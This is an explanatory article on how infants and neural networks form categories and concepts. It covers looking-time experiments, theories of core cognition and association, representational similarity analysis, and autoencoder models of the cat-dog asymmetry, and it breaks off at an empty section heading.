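# How concepts and categories develop in children and in machines

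## What a concept is and how one is detected in an infant or a network

A concept is a mental representation of a category or property that someone can use in thought and inference. A category is a set of things that a learner treats as alike, and a property is an attribute of an object, such as having whiskers. Someone who has the concept of a cat can recognise cats, expect an unfamiliar cat to eat and sleep, and think about cats when none is in the room. Developmental psychologists study how children sort the world into kinds, name those kinds, reason about them and sometimes acquire new concepts. Computer scientists study a related question about artificial neural networks, which during training form internal categories that no programmer wrote into them. Because infants cannot say what they are thinking and the numbers inside a network have no labels, researchers in both fields rely on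 indirect tests, and much of their disagreement is about what a given test measures.

### Telling apart, grouping, understanding, naming

An observer who says that a three-month-old looking at pictures "knows cats from dogs" could mean several things. The weakest claim is that the infant discriminates between the pictures, which means only that it responds differently to one than to another. It may tell two cats apart as readily as a cat and a dog. Categorisation also requires the infant to treat different cats as alike, despite visible differences, and to exclude dogs. An infant with a concept of cats has, in addition, some grasp of what sort of thing a cat is, which shows in what it expects of cats or infers about them. Knowing the word "cat" is a separate ability. A toddler can repeat the word with little idea of what it covers, and a child can understand a fair amount about cats before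 learning any name for them.

Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, granted that infants can discriminate pictures of dogs and cats, but asked, "do they know what dogs and cats are?" She distinguishes knowing what something looks like from knowing what it is. The two are also distinct in adults, who sort faces into male and female at a glance, as infants do from about five or six months, yet cannot say what information they use.

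Researchers disagree about how much an infant must show before the word "concept" applies. Alessandroni and Rodríguez (2020), in *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, reviewed 281 studies of children in roughly the first two years of life and noted that the field's founders set strict standards. Jean Piaget placed conceptual intelligence in his stage of concrete operations, well after infancy. Lev Vygotsky placed genuine conceptual thinking in adolescence and held that it required words, so no experiment could show it in a baby. Most later researchers accept "concept-like behaviours", such as acting in the same way towards several cups. This standard is easy to meet, but it counts simple grouping as understanding. An intermediate standard requires evidence of inference but not language.

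Theorists disagree about what a concept consists of. On the definition view, which goes back to Aristotle, the concept of a cat is a set of conditions that all cats and only cats meet. On the prototype view, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, the concept is a weighted summary of characteristic properties. An animal that matches the summary well enough counts as a cat, and some cats are better examples than others, a difference that psychologists call typicality. On the exemplar view, the concept consists of memories of particular cats, rather than a summary, and a person compares each new animal with those memories. On the theory view, a concept gets its content from beliefs about causes and explanations, such as the belief that something inside a kitten makes it grow into a cat.

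In *The Concept of Concepts*, Kingo (2008) says the prototype view fits the way people describe their own categories, whereas the definition view makes every member an equally good one. According to Mandler, three-month-old infants form perceptual prototypes in roughly the way adults do. If a concept were only a prototype, an infant who groups cats at that age would already have much of the concept of a cat, but on the theory view the same infant may have hardly begun to form it.

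### Reading concepts from behaviour

Most of the evidence on infants comes from where they look and for how long. In a habituation or familiarisation experiment, the experimenter shows the infant a series of different cats, until a fixed number of trials has passed or the infant's interest has dropped by a set amount. The experimenter then shows a new cat beside a dog. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so the experimenter divides the time spent looking at the dog by the total looking time. An infant who looks at the dog for 12 seconds out of 20 has a preference score of 60 per cent, where 50 per cent means no preference. Groups of three-month-olds score reliably above 50 per cent, and researchers usually conclude from such a result that the infants have grouped the new cat with the old ones and excluded the dog.

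Alessandroni and Rodríguez describe two checks needed before concluding that infants have grouped the pictures. Infants who could not tell one cat from another would also seem to group them, so the experimenter has to show that they can tell them apart. Infants might also simply prefer dogs, which a separate test has to rule out. With these checks, novelty preference is good evidence of grouping but very little evidence of understanding, and the infant may have had no such category before the experiment. Three-month-olds can form a category of horses that excludes zebras from just a dozen pictures of horses, and children under two often lose such categories within minutes. Mandler notes that results for cats and dogs are not symmetrical, in part because dogs' faces vary more, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the particular pictures.

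Violation-of-expectation experiments also measure looking time, but they use events. A toy cat goes behind a screen, the screen drops, and the infant sees either the cat or an empty stage. If infants look longer at the empty stage, but not when the cat never went behind the screen, they probably expected the cat to still be there. The method can therefore test expectations about things out of sight, which a row of pictures cannot. However, infants may look longer for many other reasons, and an unfamiliar display can hold their attention without contradicting any belief. The result also isn't specific to cats, since an infant who expects a hidden cat to persist would presumably expect the same of a shoe.

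In an object examination task, the infant handles small models one at a time, and the experimenter records only how long the infant examines each one intently. The task again relies on novelty, testing whether an infant who has handled several animals examines a vehicle longer than another animal. Mandler and her colleague Laraine McDonough found that infants of 7 to 11 months distinguished animals from vehicles, and that from 9 months they distinguished birds from similarly shaped aeroplanes. Infants did not distinguish cats from dogs at 7 months, began to do so at 9, and succeeded only at 11, about eight months later than in the picture studies.

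Mandler thinks the gap reflects two processes, an early one that registers appearance and another that works out what things are, though she concedes that nobody yet knows exactly what causes it. Photographs show finer detail than models, and handling an object may prompt a different kind of attention from looking at a picture. Small changes in procedure also affect the results. When Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow gave 12-month-olds half as many familiarisation trials, they found nearly the opposite pattern, in which the infants separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Infants have to do more to examine an object than to look at a picture, but inspecting a new item more is still only evidence of grouping.

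Testing whether infants extend a property to new items comes closest to testing inference. The experimenter gives a toy dog a drink from a cup, puts the dog away, and hands the infant the cup along with a different animal and a vehicle. In Mandler and McDonough's experiments, 14-month-olds repeated the action with the item from the appropriate domain 67 per cent of the time and with the item from the wrong domain 11 per cent of the time. They did so as readily with a fish or a bird as with a cat or a rabbit, so resemblance to the dog made no difference. They also extended an incidental property, going into a building, to both animals and vehicles, so they were not copying blindly.

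These results are evidence that infants have a concept of animals, or something near it. They are much weaker evidence for concepts of dogs and cats. Given another dog and a cat, infants were as likely to give the drink to the cat, which is reasonable because cats also drink. But 14-month-olds were also as likely to feed a bone to a bird as to a dog, although bones are associated with dogs in particular. So an infant may tell cats from dogs at three months and still not use the difference to make inferences nearly a year later. This failure does not show that the infant lacks the concept, because the infant may never have seen a dog with a bone.

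The successful result also involved help from adults. Alessandroni and Rodríguez point out that in the experiments on drinking, the demonstrator said "sip, sip, umm, good" while performing the action. They also question whether a response to a miniature dog reveals a concept of real dogs. The studies they reviewed had an average of only 14 infants per experimental condition.

### What a neural network is

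With an artificial neural network the difficulty runs the other way. Researchers can read every number inside it, and then have to work out what the numbers stand for. A network consists of units, usually in layers, and each unit holds a number, its activity. In a network for pictures the first layer holds the brightness of each point in the image, and every later layer computes its activity from the layer before. Each connection between units has a weight, which is also just a number. In one common design a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

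h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the incoming activities, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and h is the unit's own activity. With inputs of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the unit's activity is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training improves them against an objective, a rule that turns the network's output into a single number, the loss, which is larger the worse the output. The objective might be to name the animal in a photograph. In self-supervised learning it is to predict or match parts of the input itself, such as the next word of a text, and people supply no labels. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights. For each weight a program calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

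new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.3. The program updates all the weights together this way and repeats the process over very many examples.

No one assigns a particular unit in a network to respond to cats. When a unit, or a direction in the activity of many units, comes to respond to something identifiable, researchers call it a feature. They look for features with tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activity, and crosscoders, which describe several states of a network with one shared list of features. They can also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at any point in training and examine them in sequence to see when a category appeared, which psychologists cannot do with a child. A network that labels photographs correctly has grouped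 cats and produces the word "cat", but, as with a child, this doesn't show that it has a concept of cats.

### Comparing a brain with a network

A brain scan estimates the activity of small blocks of tissue. No block in an infant's brain corresponds to a particular unit in a network, so a researcher cannot compare their activity directly. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how similar the same items are to one another in each system. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe three steps in *Representational geometry*. For each system, the researcher records the pattern of activity that each item produces, then tabulates how much the patterns differ for every pair of items. Finally, the researcher correlates the two systems' tables. A common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 1 for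 uncorrelated ones.

This example uses three items (a cat, a dog and a car) and invented figures. Each system's full table would have three rows and three columns, but the diagonal is all zeros and every pair appears twice, so three numbers per system are enough.

| Pair | Infant brain: dissimilarity | Rank | Network layer: dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
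| Cat and car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The next step uses the ranks and ignores the raw figures. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend this because there is usually no ground for assuming that distances in a model and distances in a brain scan grow in proportion. The differences between the ranks are 0, 1 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. Spearman's rank correlation for n entries without ties is

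ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. Both systems treat the cat and the dog as the closest pair, and they disagree about which of the two is further from the car. (Where a model predicts ties, say because it separates animals from everything else and makes no finer distinction, Nili and colleagues prefer another rank measure, Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>.)

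Three entries can fall in only six orders, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. Real studies use far more items. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, to awake infants in a scanner at 2 and 9 months and to a group of adults. The 36 pictures make 630 pairs. The researchers used scans because looking behaviour cannot measure how the brain represents a category or show the mechanism behind it. They also ran the pictures through a deep neural network, one with many layers, and compared its tables with those from the brain. The network's arrangement of the pictures aligned with the infants'.

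Neither an alignment of this kind nor its absence establishes the mechanism. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe four units that respond to directions on a circle. If the preferred directions of all four units rotate together by 45 degrees, the similarity between directions 90 degrees apart rises from 0 to 0.5. The similarity tables therefore differ, even though a suitably adjusted readout recovers the direction perfectly both before and after the rotation.

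The opposite error, in which two systems look alike although they rely on different features, matters more for comparing children with machines. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that working from distances between patterns means setting aside what individual neurons do. An infant's brain might place cats near dogs because both have faces, and a network might do so because both have fur, yet their tables of distances could match exactly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how far similarity scores can mislead, using networks whose tasks the experimenters chose. Some networks learned to compute whether a sum was odd or even, along with simpler properties of the input. Two networks that both performed this calculation, on different parts of the input, looked less alike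 than either was to a network that computed only the simple properties.

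## What infants bring to learning

Within a few months of birth, infants respond to hidden objects in ways that suggest some grasp of how things move, and by two months their brains already group pictures by category. Psychologists disagree about what makes this possible. Some hold that evolution supplies infants with representations of objects, people and quantities. Jean Mandler holds that evolution supplies a single process for turning what infants see into simple meanings. Others think that general learning by association is enough, given a tendency to attend to things that move. All of them accept that infants start with something, but they disagree about how much and whether any of it amounts to a concept.

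### Objects, agents and number

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey argues that infants have innate systems for representing objects, agents and number. She calls these systems core cognition. Elizabeth Spelke makes a similar proposal, which she calls core knowledge. The object system represents middle-sized things and the spatial and causal relations between them. The agent system represents goals and attention. The number system estimates how many things a large set contains, and keeps exact track of only three or four things at a time.

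Carey identifies core cognition partly by its likeness to perception. Each system has its own input analysers, which pick out only one kind of entity, much as the mechanism that works out depth from two eyes ignores colour. The systems have a long evolutionary history and work the same way throughout life. For instance, when judging whether an object is the same one as before, both infants and adults rely more on where and when it moved than on its appearance. The format is probably iconic, meaning that parts of the representation stand for parts of the thing, as in a picture, though Carey describes this as a guess.

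Core cognition differs from perception because it has conceptual content. For example, no combination of shapes, colours and paths is equivalent to the idea of a goal. Infants also use its representations to decide what to do. An infant who watches crackers go into two buckets keeps a model of the crackers in each and uses the models to choose which bucket to crawl to.

Much of the evidence about what infants know about objects comes from experiments on object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment* (Mandler, 2012) describes one that Renée Baillargeon published in 1986. Infants of 6 to 8 months watched a car run down a track. Baillargeon then put a block either on the track or right beside it, hid that part of the track with a screen, and ran the car again. The infants expected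 the car to reappear when the block was beside the track, but not when the block was on it. To respond this way, they had to remember where the hidden block was and expect it to stop the car.

Some researchers object that this kind of result reflects perceptual expectations rather than a concept of an object. In both adults and infants, the visual system tracks things that pass behind screens, and it could produce such expectations by itself. Mandler accepts that many experiments cannot separate the two explanations, but she puts more weight on a mistake that infants make at 2½ to 3 months. When an object passes behind a screen with a wide opening, they don't expect to see it in the opening. Infants of this age have often seen things go briefly out of sight and come back, so an expectation copied from experience should have been correct. They seem instead to apply an overly simple rule that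 a thing behind a screen is invisible. This is good evidence that infants draw inferences about hidden things, but it doesn't show that the rule is innate. Mandler suggests that infants learn it by watching people leave the room.

Carey calls a representation innate if learning did not produce the input analysers that pick out what it refers to. Most of her evidence about objects comes from infants at least two months old, and most of her evidence about agents from infants at least five months old, which she acknowledges is a lot of time for learning. Rakison and Lupyan, in *Developing object concepts in infancy*, object to the whole approach on the same grounds, because an infant who knows something at three months has had that long to learn it.

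Carey replies that newborn chicks represent objects, and newborn goats and rats perceive depth, before they have had any opportunity to learn. This shows that evolution can produce such analysers, though not that it did so in humans. She also points out that infants begin at two months to perceive a partly hidden object as complete, to infer from a gap in a path of motion that there are two objects, and to expect solid objects not to pass through each other. They have seen things disappear behind barriers thousands of times but have probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder, yet they interpret both events correctly from the same age. If they learned each regularity from examples, Carey would expect them to learn the common ones first. She also knows of no learning process by which a creature without language could build the concept of an object from perceptual materials.

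Piecemeal learning can't easily explain why these abilities emerge at the same time, but a general improvement in attention or vision at about two months could. It could make several abilities measurable at once, whether or not infants had learned them. Before two months, infants fail to see a rod behind a barrier as one object, and Carey attributes this partly to their not noticing that its two visible ends move together. Explaining failures this way also makes her proposal difficult to refute, because success counts as evidence for an innate ability while failure may only mean that something else was missing. Rakison and Lupyan doubt that anyone can test the claim of innate knowledge at all.

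### Simple meanings from motion and space

Mandler proposes that early concepts come from a single innate process, perceptual meaning analysis, rather than from separate innate systems for objects and agents. When an infant attends to something, especially something moving, this process discards most of the detail and keeps a simplified record of the path and the spatial relations, called an image-schema. For an apple going into a bowl, the image-schema might show a blob entering a rough circle that is open at the top.

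The sketches draw on a short list of innate primitives, such as a thing, a path, the start of a path, contact, a container and moving out of sight. Infants combine them into their first concepts:

| Concept | How Mandler builds it |
|---|---|
| Animal | A thing that starts moving without contact and interacts with other things, even from a distance |
| Inanimate thing | A thing that doesn't move, or starts only on contact, and doesn't interact from a distance |
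| Containment | A container, with paths into and out of it |
| Attachment | Contact without motion |
| Tight fit | Being in a container, with motion blocked |

In earlier work Mandler also listed animate motion, the characteristic way living things move, as a primitive, but she has since dropped it. Infants prefer to look at biological motion from birth, but they may notice the difference between it and other motion without having a concept of it. At five months they attribute goals even to inert objects that follow certain kinds of path.

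Mandler uses "concept" to mean a unit of meaning that can enter conscious thought. Her best evidence that infants have concepts is that they can recall events. Infants of 6 months can watch an adult perform a single action and imitate it later, and by 9 months they can reproduce a sequence in the right order. Adults with amnesia, who cannot bring past events to mind, fail at this task. Infants also seem to remember the information that her theory emphasises. At 5 months, they remember what happened in an event better than the objects or faces involved.

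Carey objects that no process of this kind could turn representations of paths into representations of intentions. Mandler agrees but replies that it doesn't have to, because infants at first understand a goal only as the place where a path leads, and the idea of trying to reach it comes later, from their own bodily experience. She explains force similarly. Infants of about four months perceive one object setting another in motion, but Mandler thinks they see only motion passing from one to the other. They learn about force when they start pushing against heavy things and feel the resistance.

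The result of one experiment is compatible with both of these explanations. Infants of 5 to 6 months were not surprised when a box that had moved by itself stayed in mid-air after someone let go of it. The experimenters concluded that infants think such a box has an internal source of energy. Mandler suggests the infants may have taken it for something like a bird, an explanation that requires less innate knowledge.

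Rakison and Lupyan think it is unnecessary to posit separate processes for perceptual categories and concepts, and say that Mandler has never tested whether infants classify things by an abstract idea of how they move. In Rakison's experiments, 18-month-olds grouped toys by parts such as legs and wheels, and used the same parts to decide which toys should walk and which should roll. An infant who has learned that things with legs walk could pass many tests of the concept of an animal. Mandler replies that she is not proposing two independent systems, since the process she proposes works on perceptual information and the concepts it produces guide later perception. She also allows that infants could learn details such as the shape of a dog as a neural network does. Her reply does not establish which cue infants rely on in the toy experiments.

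### Learning by association

Rakison and Lupyan propose that infants learn about animals and objects mainly by registering which properties occur together. Infants first associate visible properties, such as legs and eyes. As their memory improves and they encode information faster, they add motion, which is harder to follow because it is intermittent and keeps changing. An infant who has associated legs with self-propelled movement can then expect a stationary animal to move by itself. A few innate biases, above all a preference for looking at moving things, narrow the associations infants form. This addresses a common objection to theories of association, that the world contains too many correlations for a learner to know which ones matter.

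Rakison and Lupyan built this proposal into a small neural network. Its input describes a simple animated object in three groups of numbers, one for the body, one for the parts attached to it and one for the path it takes across the screen. At each moment the network predicts the next frame from the current frame and a copy of its own previous activity, which serves as short-term memory. All the information passes through shared hidden layers, so the network can learn that certain parts go with a certain path. To represent the preference for motion, they multiplied the errors on the body, moving parts and path by 1, 5 and 10, so that training put more weight on reducing errors about movement.

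Training took place in two stages. In the first, the network saw objects with correlations like those Rakison and Lupyan assume infants meet in the world. In the second, it saw the objects from an actual infant experiment. Some connections learned quickly and others slowly, and the slow ones stayed fixed in the second stage so that new examples would not erase earlier learning. Networks that stood for older infants had more hidden units, forgot less and received more of the first kind of training. Prediction error stood in for looking time:

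total error = body error ÷ U<sub>body</sub> + parts error ÷ U<sub>parts</sub> + path error ÷ U<sub>path</sub>

Each U is the corresponding error of an untrained network. If swapping the parts of two familiar objects raises the total, the network must have learned something about which parts belong with which body or path.

Rakison and Diane Poulin-Dubois had already run this experiment on infants. At 10 months infants learned none of the correlations, at 14 months they learned only which parts went with which path, and at 18 months they learned all of them. The 14-month-olds succeeded only if the parts moved. Networks simulating 14-month-olds behaved the same way, and still did after Rakison and Lupyan changed several settings.

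A model with so many adjustable settings can often fit results that its makers already know, so a new prediction is a better test. Rakison and Lupyan added spoken names to the input. When a name was paired with particular moving parts and a particular path, but not with a particular body, the network associated the name with the parts. When the name was paired with the parts and the body but not the path, the network associated it with the body. This prediction was surprising because earlier work with stationary objects suggested that by this age children take a name to refer to the whole object.

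They then tested 18-month-olds, 12 in each of two experiments. The infants watched animated objects while a voice said "neem" or "liff". Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters changed one element at a time. In the first experiment, infants looked at a familiar event for an average of 7.2 seconds. They looked for 10.8 seconds when the parts had changed, 11.9 when the name had changed and 8.5 when the path had changed. Only the first two changes broke the link between name and parts, so this matches the prediction. In the second experiment, the infants looked longer after a change of name or body, which again matched the network's results.

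The support is weak, however. Overall comparisons of the four kinds of test event showed no significant difference in looking times in either experiment. The predicted differences were significant only when Rakison and Lupyan compared particular pairs of events using one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. Because there were 12 infants and their looking times varied widely, the result needs repeating before it can be treated as strong evidence.

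Carey's more basic objection is that a baby could learn by association that when one bounded shape slips behind another, a similar shape will probably emerge on the other side, but this would be a generalisation about shapes and edges and would not involve the concept of an object. Rakison and Lupyan answer that associations support the same predictions and inferences, so nothing more is needed to explain what infants do. But their network's input already separated an object's body from its parts and its path. They write that they had to separate the body from its motion so that the object would remain the same when it changed position. Working out which parts of a scene form one lasting object is what core cognition is supposed to do. Rakison and Lupyan claim only that association is enough to learn how different objects move, and their simulations support that claim, provided the objects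 have already been picked out.

### What a network starts with

Linda Smith and her colleagues, whose work Rakison and Lupyan regard as close to their own, think the question "innate or learned?" is badly posed. In their view, what an infant does in an experiment depends on its body, its history and the task together, so nobody can divide the result into innate and learned parts. Rakison and Lupyan's model has this problem, since its older networks had both more units and more experience. But a researcher can choose a network's starting conditions and change them one at a time.

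These starting conditions give a network its inductive bias, whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. Part of the bias comes from the architecture, the arrangement of units and connections. If a network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, what it learns about a cat on the left also applies to a cat on the right. The objective is another source. A network can only find regularities that are in its training data, which someone has to choose, but the data are not a bias in this sense.

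Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used this approach to test how much a network could learn about the physical world from what children see. They trained it on BabyView, 868 hours of first-person video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. The footage amounts to roughly three months of waking life. They also trained a version on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

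The system, called the Zero-shot World Model, follows three principles. The first concerns the objective. The network receives two frames of video, between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, but sees only the first one in full. The program divides the second frame into small square patches, hides 90 per cent of them at random, and trains the network to reconstruct the whole frame by minimising

loss = average of ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

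where f₂ is the real second frame, f̂₂ is the network's reconstruction, and the double bars measure the size of the difference between them. The few visible patches contain too little information to show what things look like, so the network has to take their appearance from the first frame. It uses the patches to work out how the objects and the camera have moved. This separates appearance from motion, although nobody tells the network to separate them.

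The second principle is to get answers from the trained network by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions. To find the outline of a cup, a program shifts one small patch of the cup and uses the network to predict the next frame. If the network has learned that the parts of a cup move together, the rest of the cup also moves in the prediction while the table stays still, and the program marks everything that moved as one object. This method is called "zero-shot" because the network receives no labelled examples of the task. The third principle is to combine simple procedures into more complex ones. A procedure that tracks points between frames can also compare the views from two eyes to judge depth, or detect which pixels moved with the shifted patch.

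The network trained on BabyView was over 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points in a scene was further away, where guessing would give 50 per cent. It tracked points in real videos about as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data, and rivalled several such systems at outlining objects. On a test of everyday physics, in which a hand pushed, lifted or separated objects, it approached 100 per cent in almost every category. The version trained on one child's video did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the recordings in order of the child's age. The published version of V-JEPA2, which predicts hidden parts of a video as internal features instead of pixels, also came close to 100 per cent on the physics test, but the version Aw and colleagues trained on BabyView did not.

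The physics scores are less impressive than they sound. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real later frame than the starting frame was, so the network only had to move the object roughly the right way. It also received the hand's final position. The network compares only two frames and has no memory beyond them, so Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, which is central to the evidence about infants.

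They describe the system as "architectural nativism", in which the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for extracting answers are innate, and the network learns the content from experience. They think their results challenge theories that infants have extensive innate content. The results weaken Carey's argument that no known process could learn such things without language. A two-month-old has also been awake for much longer than the 132 hours of footage, so lack of time does not rule out learning. However, the child who supplied the footage was at least nine months old and could already direct its gaze and handle objects, so we can infer little from it about what a newborn could learn from its own blurred and mostly passive view.

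The system also has more built into it than "architectural nativism" suggests. When Aw and colleagues hid equal proportions of both frames, performance fell substantially, so much of the success depends on their decision about how much of each frame to hide. The procedure for outlining objects treats whatever moves together as an object, which is very close to one of the principles Spelke attributes to infants. Aw and colleagues wrote that procedure themselves and suggest that its counterpart in a child might be a neural circuit specified by evolution. By Carey's definition, an unlearned mechanism that picks out objects is an innate input analyser. On this reading, the network learns how things move but begins with a way of finding objects, and someone who believes in core cognition could accept much of that.

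### Wide knowledge and weak vision

Models that learn mainly from text and labelled pictures can acquire a great deal of knowledge without the visual abilities that children develop early. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) presents a test of 388 visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a tangled line to its end or finding two identical shapes. Adults scored 94.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the tested models that could read both text and images, scored 49.7 per cent, and in a pilot study it was roughly 20 per cent behind six-year-olds. On following lines it scored 13.2 per cent, against 89.5 per cent for adults, although Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on a well-known test of college-level questions with pictures. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

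Chen and colleagues conclude that these models lacked fundamental visual abilities that people acquire before language. But the puzzles are a poor measure of what infants know, because they come from sources such as textbooks for children under 12, and no baby could attempt most of them. The models may also have struggled partly because they had to answer in words. A child can solve a maze by drawing a line through it. When Chen and colleagues let image-generating models mark their answers on the picture, the results were promising for following lines and spotting small differences, though the models were still unreliable.

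## Forming categories from what is seen

Infants of three or four months who have seen a series of cats look longer at a dog than at a new cat. But infants who have seen 12 photographs of dogs, two at a time, show no preference between a new dog and a cat. They apparently form a category of cats that excludes dogs, or a category of dogs that includes cats, depending on which animals they see first. Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and a colleague reported this odd result in 1993, and it has guided much of the later research.

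Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, report that the usual checks found no prior preference that could explain the results and confirmed that infants could tell members of the same category apart. Infants also looked longer at a bird after seeing either cats or dogs, so the category they formed from dogs included cats but excluded birds.

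Infants seem to rely mostly on the head to tell cats from dogs. Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, concluded from eight experiments that the face and the outline of the head were necessary and sufficient for infants to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. However, in *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001), infants also formed separate categories from black silhouettes, which show no eyes or nose, so the features inside the face are useful but not necessary.

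### A small network with the same asymmetry

Mareschal and colleagues reproduced the result with an autoencoder, a network whose training objective is to reproduce its own input. Theirs had ten input units, eight hidden units and ten output units. Because ten numbers had to pass through eight units, the network could not simply copy them and had to exploit regularities in the examples. Nobody told it which animals were cats. The measure of failure was

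error = sum of (output − input)²

over the ten outputs. As in Rakison and Lupyan's model, error stood in for looking time. The theory is that an infant keeps looking at a picture until its internal representation matches what it sees, so a picture unlike the earlier ones holds its attention for longer.

The networks' input came from the photographs that the infants had seen. For each of 18 cats and 18 dogs, the researchers measured ten properties, including nose length, the distance between the eyes and leg length, and rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1. They trained each network on six pairs of cats or six pairs of dogs, with 250 weight updates per pair, and then tested it on new cats and dogs. They repeated this with 50 networks, each starting from different random weights. Networks trained on cats made much larger errors on new dogs than on new cats, while networks trained on dogs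 did only slightly worse on cats than on dogs.

The asymmetry might have arisen because dogs were harder to learn, so the researchers also trained networks until every output was within 0.2 of its target. The asymmetry remained. After training on cats, the average error was 0.26 for a new cat and 0.45 for a new dog. After training on dogs, it was 0.35 for a new dog and 0.41 for a new cat.

Nose width shows why. Among the dogs, the average was 0.53 and the standard deviation was 0.20, so the range within two standard deviations of the average was 0.13 to 0.93. Among the cats, the average was 0.24 and the standard deviation was only 0.07, which gives a range of 0.10 to 0.38. A typical cat's nose is well within the range for dogs, but a typical dog's nose is outside the range for cats. A network trained on cats was never trained to produce a value like 0.53, so its output for a typical dog is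 too low and its error is large.

Mareschal and colleagues counted nine of the 18 cats within the dogs' range on all ten properties, but only two of the 18 dogs within the cats' range. The imbalance is real, though they somewhat overstate it when they write that most of the cats could pass for dogs, since nine is only half.

The researchers also tested the model's predictions on infants. When they trained networks on a mixture of eight cats and four dogs, or the reverse, the asymmetry persisted, even though the contrast might have helped the networks separate the two animals. They then showed the same mixtures to 48 infants, who behaved as the networks had. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002) used the model to predict how learning a second category would interfere with memory of the first. The predicted interference depended on which animal came first, and infants showed the same pattern.

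A stricter test is to change the pictures and see whether the infants' categories change too. In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) chose very varied breeds of cat and similar-looking breeds of dog, so that the cats' range of appearance now covered the dogs'. For another set, they chose cats and dogs whose ranges overlapped very little, but kept the dogs more varied. They also altered some of the pictures slightly. Adults still sorted both sets into cats and dogs almost perfectly. The table gives the share of looking time infants spent on the kind of animal they had seen less often or not at all.

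| Pictures | After cats: looking at the dog | After dogs: looking at the cat |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs' range covers the cats' (mixed series) | 58.3% | 47.7% (no reliable preference) |
| Cats' range covers the dogs' | 56.1% (no reliable preference) | 72.7% |
| Little overlap, dogs more varied | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The asymmetry reversed with the second set and disappeared with the third, as the networks had predicted. It depends on whether one animal's range contains the other's, and the third set shows that greater variety among the dogs isn't enough to produce it.

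The 56.1 per cent score counts as no preference and the 58.3 per cent score as a preference, but the first came from 12 infants and the second from 24. With more infants, the 56.1 per cent score might have been reliable too. The difference between 56.1 and 72.7 per cent is better evidence for the reversal, because it was statistically significant.

These experiments make a good case that infants form the categories during the session, from the pictures in front of them. The network does not show how infants identify the relevant properties, because it did not have to find features such as noses in the photographs. The researchers gave it ten measurements, chosen partly on the basis of where infants look.

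### Whether these categories are only perceptual

Quinn's group and Mandler agree that the picture experiments do not show that a three-month-old knows what a dog is, but they disagree about what happens to the category later. In Quinn and Eimas's view, the perceptual category grows into the concept as infants gradually add information that is not visible in a picture, such as what dogs eat, to what they know about how dogs look. Mandler thinks that concepts originate separately, from what things do, and that perceptual categories are used mainly to recognise things.

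Mandler argues that nobody has explained how or when a category based on looks would turn into one based on kinds. She also argues that an account based on appearance needs too many exceptions. Infants rely on shape to separate pictures of horses from zebras, yet they also separate model birds from model aeroplanes of nearly the same shape. A theorist who suggests that they switch to texture or curved edges must also explain when they switch, and why an infant would infer that curved things drink. Quinn and Eimas made the opposite complaint in 1997, that Mandler's second process was unnecessary and that she had added it to suit particular results.

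French and colleagues cite a finding that weakens part of Mandler's case. The cat-dog asymmetry also appeared in 9-month-olds who handled toy animals, in a task that Mandler thinks may use concepts. If behaviour in that task also depends on the spread of visible properties, success in it is not a reliable sign of conceptual thought. The finding doesn't explain how infants tell animals from vehicles, though, or why they extend drinking to a fish.

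Other experiments found no asymmetry at 10 months, possibly because knowledge about cats and dogs had begun to override appearance. Mermillod (2013) offers an explanation that doesn't require this knowledge. The model's asymmetry depends on correlations between properties, such as whether animals with long noses also have long legs, so the change in infants might reflect how they use these correlations.

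Mandler's view and Quinn's are both compatible with all the results of the picture task, so the argument has been hard to settle with that task. French and colleagues even allow that infants might already have some concept of cats but fail to retrieve it when they see the photographs. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to show whether the categories infants form by looking influence the inferences they make months later.

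### Categories in the brain at two months

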